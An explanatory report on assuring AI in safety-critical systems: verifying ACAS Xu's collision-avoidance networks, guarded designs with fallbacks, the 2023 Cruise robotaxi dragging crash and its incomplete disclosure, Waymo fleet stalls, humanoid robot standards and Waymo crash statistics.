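ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a newer generation of the collision-avoidance equipment that every large airliner carries. Researchers have proposed replacing ACAS Xu's decision table with small neural networks. These have become a standard test for methods that try to prove how a learned component behaves, and they are small enough for such proofs. Parts of the original table can also serve as a guard. ACAS Xu therefore allows researchers to compare preventing a catastrophe by proving that an AI component is safe with preventing one by protecting the aircraft from the component's mistakes.

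### From a table to 45 networks

The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary, and the others are weak turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

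To work out the best advisory for each situation in advance, engineers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. They looked for the policy that best balanced the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored a score for every advisory in every situation in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest score. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

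In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early prototype that stores the same policy in 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. It takes the remaining five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 nodes and produces five scores. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a language model has.

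Replacing the table with a neural network saves memory but makes the system harder to check. Engineers can inspect every entry in a table because the number is finite, whereas a network also gives answers for all the points between its training examples, where it may depart from the table. Developers had earlier run ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault in a continuous range of inputs.

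### What the 2017 proofs established

Each node in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function max(0, x), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If an engineer knew which sums were positive and which negative, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try.

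Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample, an input within a stated range that produces a forbidden output. It starts with values that may break the max(0, x) rule at some nodes and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into a positive and a negative case for a node only after repairing that node five times. After it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the rest often had only one possible state. If it exhausts every case without finding a counterexample, no input in the range produces a forbidden output. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

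Katz and colleagues checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
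| Intruder straight ahead, slower and flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Four further properties, each requiring one particular advisory in one region | 1 each | Proved |

The counterexample in the sixth row is an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but it means they settled part of the specification after seeing the result.

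The third row shows what a proof of this kind contains. Burton's contract, in which assumptions about an input must imply a guarantee about the output, takes this form here:

"Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, if the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

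Reluplex proved this contract for all 42 networks in just under eight hours, though nobody can prove such a contract for street scenes. The proof covers every combination of values in the range, including those that no simulation would try. It does not show which way the aircraft will turn, or what the network will advise when the intruder is 1,900 feet away.

### What verification can handle in 2026

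Current tools combine quick estimates with selective splitting. Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each term is at most 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a tool splits the range at zero. The second term is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative, so the output is at most 1 in both halves. The best tools do this for networks with many thousands of nodes, using graphics processors to estimate many cases at once.

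An annual competition tracks the progress of neural network verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported on eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported on 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, by proof or counterexample. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu questions, some of which took days or never finished in the original work, and now limits each to 116 seconds.

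The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its 18 questions concern only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, are mostly very small. Those that classify images have two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. One set of problems concerns the safety of chatbots, but its network is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences after a language model has converted them into numbers, so a proof about the classifier does not verify the language model. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

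A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors could in principle invalidate Reluplex's results. In 2026 the organisers recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none recorded. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This would help aircraft certification, because engineers could rely on a small checker without needing to know how the much larger verifier works.

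### Why correct advice may not keep aircraft apart

Every network could satisfy the proved property about an approaching intruder, and a head-on encounter could still end in a near mid-air collision. The property applies when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, and an approach within 500 feet at the same height counts as a near mid-air collision. The property concerns only whether the advice is sensible at one moment, while keeping the aircraft apart depends on all the earlier advice and on how the aircraft responded to it.

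Closed-loop analysis covers the whole sequence in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns for a second, the distances and angles change, and the network for the new situation gives the next advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presented closed-loop safety proofs for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempted a proof for the 45 networks over their full range of speeds and angles.

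Bak and Tran worked backwards from all possible near mid-air collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid so that there were only finitely many cases to run. They repeated this step second by second. If a chain of steps reached back to when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it described a complete encounter that ended in a near collision. They replayed each such encounter without the rounding to check that the near collision still occurred.

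The method usually found a confirmed near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steered it back in. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system across many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

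Simulation would probably have missed the most surprising cases. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Each batch produced an average of 17 near collisions between aircraft at the same height, but 0.07 when the aircraft started at different heights, or about one in every 14 batches. These figures do not predict rates in real traffic, because the simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range.

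Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Even the lower speed, about 590 knots, is faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof would apply to few unmanned aircraft. It also applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. Designers could build that rounding into the real system, which would then behave much like a large table again.

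The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A collision under such favourable conditions is strong evidence against the prototype, but a proof of safety under them is weaker evidence in its favour because real intruders turn and sensors make errors.

### Guards and fallbacks

A guarded design can tolerate some mistakes by the network, because a trusted fallback takes over when the guard detects a dangerous action or its effects. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes how to add AI to an existing control system this way. In each control cycle, a monitor selects either the AI or the old control software to run the next cycle.

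If the old software is also the only protection against accidents, the developer has to support three claims: that the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the old software can recover from the state in which it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. In collision avoidance, for example, a monitor that intervened only when a fast intruder was 1,800 feet ahead would identify the danger correctly, but too late for the old software to avoid it.

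*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that uses parts of the original table as protection. Its "safety net" stores the table's answers for selected regions, or boxes, of possible inputs. A check module looks for the current situation in these boxes, and the system uses the stored answer if there is a match and the network's answer otherwise. The system doesn't need to recognise bad advice in flight, because it never uses the network's answer inside the boxes. For this to work, engineers must establish before the flight that the boxes cover every region where the network might depart dangerously from the table.

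A larger network can copy the table more closely, which leaves fewer boxes to store, but the network itself takes up more memory. The 2026 paper examines how the network's depth, width and other features affect the combined size, and it provides the first public, reproducible implementation, for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses a data structure instead of a network, and saves space by storing repeated patterns only once.

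The safety net protects against differences between the network and the table, but not against errors that affect both. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the check module searches in the wrong place and may return an answer that suits a different encounter. Boeing's MCAS was also vulnerable to wrong sensor readings.

An illustrative calculation shows how much such shared causes matter. Suppose a network gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 flight hours and a guard misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, dangerous advice gets through at this rate:

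1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

Now suppose that whatever misleads the network, such as a faulty sensor, often misleads the guard too, so that it misses one in ten:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per hour

The result is 100 times worse, although the network is no less reliable than before. Safety depends on how often the guard fails when the network has already failed, and tests of the guard under ordinary conditions do not measure this. Even a rare shared cause can account for most of the combined failures. If one dangerous error in 100 comes from a fault that always defeats the guard, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of the rest, dangerous advice gets through about once in 91,000 hours, 11 times as often as in the first calculation. All these rates are far above aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

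### Whether to trust the AI or the guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that designers should place as little trust as possible in AI components and rely on guards. They start from the limits of testing. If a system has run for some number of hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failure is only about even. Engineers of conventional software can predict further ahead because they understand the design. If that understanding makes them 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults, the same test supports a prediction over a period about ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands learned components well enough to claim such confidence, so testing them supports much weaker predictions.

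Winther and Fredriksen largely agree, and add that the restrictions needed to make AI provably safe would make it less useful. If an independent safety function already protects the system, a mistake by the AI only triggers that function. The mistake then makes the system somewhat less reliable, and developers need much less evidence to show that it meets a reliability target than a safety target.

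Simple guards also have drawbacks. A car that brakes hard for every uncertain object would be unpleasant to ride in, and an unnecessary emergency stop can itself cause a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, the middle layer could use AI to avoid hazards early. It would not need to be highly dependable, since its purpose would be to ensure that the crude but trustworthy emergency brake rarely had to intervene.

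The greatest difficulty for this position is that a guard must detect the danger. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so conventional software can check them. A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area needs only the drone's position, and one that limits insulin doses needs only the dose size. A guard for a car must locate pedestrians, which usually requires a neural network. If it relies on the same picture of the street as the main system, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from that picture.

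Additional sensors do not necessarily solve this. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never determined her path. Developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them. They also concede that no practical test can show that two perception systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

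One proposal is to give a car several simple guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might work in dense traffic, while cameras with conventional image processing and speed control might work on a motorway. This would make perception easier, but the car would need another trustworthy component to recognise which conditions apply.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, seek to assure the learned components themselves. They argue that traditional safety engineering does not fit systems that learn and operate in open environments, where nobody can list all the conditions in advance. They would specify each component, estimate how uncertain its outputs are, and reduce that uncertainty to an acceptable level through testing, formal verification and monitoring in use. The AMLAS method, which Winther and Fredriksen summarise, organises such evidence for a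 machine-learning component in six stages. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Rueß and Burton include checks during operation. The two approaches differ mainly in how much a safety case may rely on the AI.

Rueß and Burton's approach deals with perception directly, which is its main advantage for cars, but the evidence on perception is still thin. Proofs about image networks typically show that small changes to a picture do not change the network's answer. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this is a different property from accuracy. A stable network could still consistently mistake a person for a shadow. Rueß and Burton describe many of their own claims as hypotheses that need further support.

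Proponents of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs that cover the system's surroundings as well. Their approach requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of the outcomes to avoid, and a verifier that proves the AI will avoid them within that model. Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example, with equations for two aircraft as the world model, the 500-foot limit as the specification, and the backward search as the verifier. The results support the approach, because the search found dangerous encounters that proofs about single pieces of advice could not reveal.

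Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative. Proofs may well become easier to produce, as the success of vibecheck suggests, but the world model is a separate problem. Even for two aircraft, Bak and Tran had to assume that the intruder flies straight. A model of a street would have to describe how every arrangement of people, light and weather appears to a camera. If the model instead took pedestrians' positions as given, the proof would assume that perception works, which is what is in doubt.

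All three approaches are therefore strongest where simple instruments can measure the danger. Guards have the advantage there because they rely on the fewest assumptions about the AI. Where detecting the danger requires learned perception, developers also need evidence that the perception is reliable, and should assume the guard will often fail at the same time as the system it checks.

### Aviation rules and standards for AI

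Aviation standards already cover guards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses using conventional components to check complex ones in flight. Winther and Fredriksen cite a 2021 ASTM standard that allows such checks as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe.

A joint group of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, is working on the learned components themselves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* places the hybrid version of ACAS Xu within the group's framework for assurance cases, a more general form of the safety case. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has studied formal proofs as a source of evidence. Ladner and colleagues cite its 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods for "learning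 assurance", meaning evidence that a learned component is fit for its purpose. Collins has also given the verification competition networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last.

Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in 2024. Technical reports give information but set no requirements. In 2025, Winther and Fredriksen described standards in this area as still emerging. They also hold that AI in a safety-critical role needs the same level of assurance as any other software in that role.

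Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future certification of civil aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to show that the specification captures what the system should do, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. Engineers have a clear standard of correctness for a network that copies ACAS Xu's table, because they can compare its answers with the table's. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians, so developers of a network for that task would struggle with the first requirement before they could attempt a proof.

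## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco: when the safe stop causes harm

A fallback protects people only if it suits the situation. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

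Most of what is publicly known comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and released together (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent produced a technical analysis, with parts blacked out to protect business information. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

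### The collision

The robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both accelerated across the junction. A pedestrian was crossing at the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

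| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
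| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The second movement followed from two errors in how the software interpreted the scene. Just before the impact, the car's bodywork hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, leaving only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The collision software used her last tracked position to infer where the car had been hit, and wrongly recorded a side collision. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but it graded the side collision as less severe and ordered a stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better place to stop.

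The collision software lacked the pedestrian's position at this point. A wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Better recognition of people would not have helped because, according to Exponent, the software already responded to every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

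### Which harm the robotaxi could have avoided

The Nissan's driver caused the first injury, and without that driver the robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian. Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her depends on what it is compared with. Exponent estimated that people need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but would have had only 2.9 seconds.

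A computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have hit the pedestrian if it had received a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. Braking at that moment would have left no time to recognise her, but the software was already tracking both her and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. The software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route and did not check whether she and the Nissan might hit each other.

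When they did, the robotaxi was about 75 feet from the point where it would hit her and needed little more than 20 feet to stop. Exponent concludes in its summary that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure for braking distance.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up earlier. It more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the robotaxi arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond when the unexpected happened.

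The dragging is much less disputed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman has no doubt that the pull-over made the injuries much worse. So another driver at least partly caused the robotaxi's impact, but the robotaxi's own response caused the dragging, after the accident had ended for the moment.

### The minimal risk condition

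The robotaxi pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for the state an automated vehicle should enter when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, which describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. J3016 also explicitly does not attempt to define safety.

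Cruise matched the way its car stopped to the severity of the fault. After a moderate malfunction, the car was to pull over. After a partial loss of its main driving functions, it would slow gradually and avoid places such as junctions. If it lost all of those functions, it would stop quickly in its lane. A car at the kerb is usually safer than one in the middle of the road, but getting there takes working sensors, software and a map. After a collision, any of these may be unreliable, and there may be a person under the car.

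Koopman therefore proposes that a vehicle should not move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who could be underneath it. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who could check this. They were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for the assistants' confirmation as one of the precautions that would have prevented the dragging entirely.

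Cruise's stalled cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and the company had faced intense criticism for it. Koopman suggests this as one reason Cruise might have preferred to keep its cars moving, since such pressure gives a design team a strong incentive to clear the road quickly.

A much cruder mechanism ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made the wheels turn at different rates, and a monitor of wheel rotation then put the car into a degraded state that stopped it. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor had no information about pedestrians, so the mistake about her position could not affect it.

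### Searching for hazards without a malfunction

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 deals mainly with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, so following it would not necessarily have exposed this hazard. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448, addresses hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or abilities are inadequate for the situation. The standard's term for these shortcomings is "functional insufficiencies".

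ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses well ahead of the car | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| **Unknown** | An odd scene that nobody has listed, which the car handles well | A dangerous scene that nobody has thought of or met |

Engineers start with the known unsafe scenarios. They can improve the system, restrict where and when it operates, and then test whether each scenario has become safe enough. They have to search for the unknown unsafe scenarios through expert analysis, simulations that combine conditions in unusual ways, and long periods of driving. Each one they find becomes a known scenario that they can work on. The goal is to make both groups small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Developers can't measure the unknown group directly,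 so they have to estimate its size from how often new ones still turn up.

Cruise's insufficiency was that the collision software could misjudge the position of a person low down and close to the car. The triggering condition, in Burton's sense, was a pedestrian on the ground in front of the bumper. The recall notice Cruise filed a month later describes the defect in almost the same way. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) lists 950 affected units and warns that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. In the standard's terms, the scenario had moved from unknown and unsafe to known and, if the update works, safe.

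Cruise was unlikely to discover this danger through driving alone, since this was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. The full sequence of events, which staff called an "insane hypothetical", was extraordinary, but the danger did not depend on the Nissan. A cyclist who fell, or a pedestrian whom the robotaxi itself knocked down, could also have ended up under the car.

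An analyst using Leveson's STPA would start from the hazard, "the car moves while a person is underneath it", and wouldn't need to predict how the person got there. This makes searching for unknown scenarios far more manageable. Koopman similarly concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

### Incomplete disclosure and the end of the service

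By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), staff played a video and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact.

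The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. The state's utilities commission had widened Cruise's permission to carry paying passengers only that August (CPUC, 2023). In December, the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (CPUC, 2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise eventually agreed to pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

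Federal penalties were larger. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and placed Cruise under closer oversight for at least two years. Cruise also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes the offence as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise's later admission carries more weight, since a company has little reason to accept a criminal charge it could easily rebut.

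All three penalties were for what Cruise reported, not for the collision. Disclosure directly affects safety when a whole fleet runs the same software. For about three weeks after the crash, other Cruise cars with the same defect carried passengers. The DMV could have stopped them, but for part of that time it lacked the most important fact. Koopman thinks Cruise should have halted the fleet itself. Cruise's chief executive had justified continuing by calling the crash extremely rare.

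The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was therefore not the only reason for the closure, although it had kept Cruise from running a driverless service in San Francisco while its rival Waymo continued.

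### When a whole fleet stops

Requiring the Cruise car to wait for a person to check the scene would have protected the pedestrian under it. But the same rule can immobilise a fleet when applied more widely, as it did when Waymo's cars waited for remote confirmation during San Francisco's power failure of December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

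According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Some invented figures show how they can fail in a large one. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote assistants, who can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. If each car normally makes a request every two hours, the assistants receive about 500 an hour and hardly any car waits.

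Now suppose a blackout makes every car send a request after 15 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 1,200 an hour, and each answer buys a quarter of an hour of driving:

1,200 answers per hour × 0.25 hours = 300 cars in motion

The other 700 stand still, each for about 35 minutes. No car has malfunctioned, and each one is following a cautious rule.

Axios reported that the outage also hit mobile phone networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. In such a disaster, the cars might lose contact with remote staff just when people most needed the roads. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford, described robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants deal with each car separately.

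Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced an update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but more crossings will depend on the car's own perception, without a person checking it.

The two incidents call for different rules because they place different demands on remote staff. Serious collisions usually involve one car at a time, so someone can examine each car before it moves. A blackout affects much of the fleet at once, and if the fallback needs a person for every car, there will not be enough staff. Operators therefore need to test the safe state for the whole fleet as well as for a single car, including what happens when hundreds of cars enter it within a few minutes.

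### Robots that fall when the power is cut

The emergency stop on a factory robot usually cuts power to its motors. A robot arm bolted to the floor can then come to rest, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power can cause a fall more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The article gives the example of a 150-pound (68 kg) robot. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 530 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from more than five metres.

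A designer could make the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off. Like Cruise's pull-over, moving to a safer position requires working parts and an accurate picture of the surroundings. If a motor or balance sensor has failed, the robot may be unable to crouch, and if a child is standing close by, crouching may hurt the child. Keeping people out of reach avoids both problems, but it rules out much of what buyers want a humanoid to do. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including ways to control a robot during hardware failures and falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which lag behind the technology.

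Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around factories. According to a proposal hosted by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover factories. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. The standard was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

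Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes, shops or hospitals. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), from the Humanoid Study Group of the engineering association IEEE, is part of a broader effort. It proposes a framework for future standards and devotes a chapter to stability, but it is not itself a standard.

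Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan to write those standards by 2028. It also reports a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, well before ISO's standard is due. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry went further and proposed mandatory national standards, including one each for mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start these standards projects, so manufacturers do not yet have finished rules to follow. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, Xinhua, 2026) notes that humanoids are already entering home care, elderly care and childcare.

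## Waymo's driving record: what crash statistics can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Cruise's fleet had driven a little over five million when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's mileage is large enough to give good statistical evidence that its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, but too small to show with confidence how often they kill. Crash counts also miss defects that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses.

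### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the comparison itself, using the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Waymo's researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The researchers count every crash that involved contact with a Waymo in traffic, regardless of fault, and classify it by the worst injury to anyone involved.

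The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It covers all drivers of passenger vehicles, including drunk and distracted drivers, but excludes freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, the researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Multiplying the resulting rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

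| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from a simpler method than Waymo's confidence intervals, one that treats the human benchmark as exact and only Waymo's count as subject to chance. Even the lower ends of the ranges are large reductions, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result. The last row is the least certain, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction in that row to 90 per cent.

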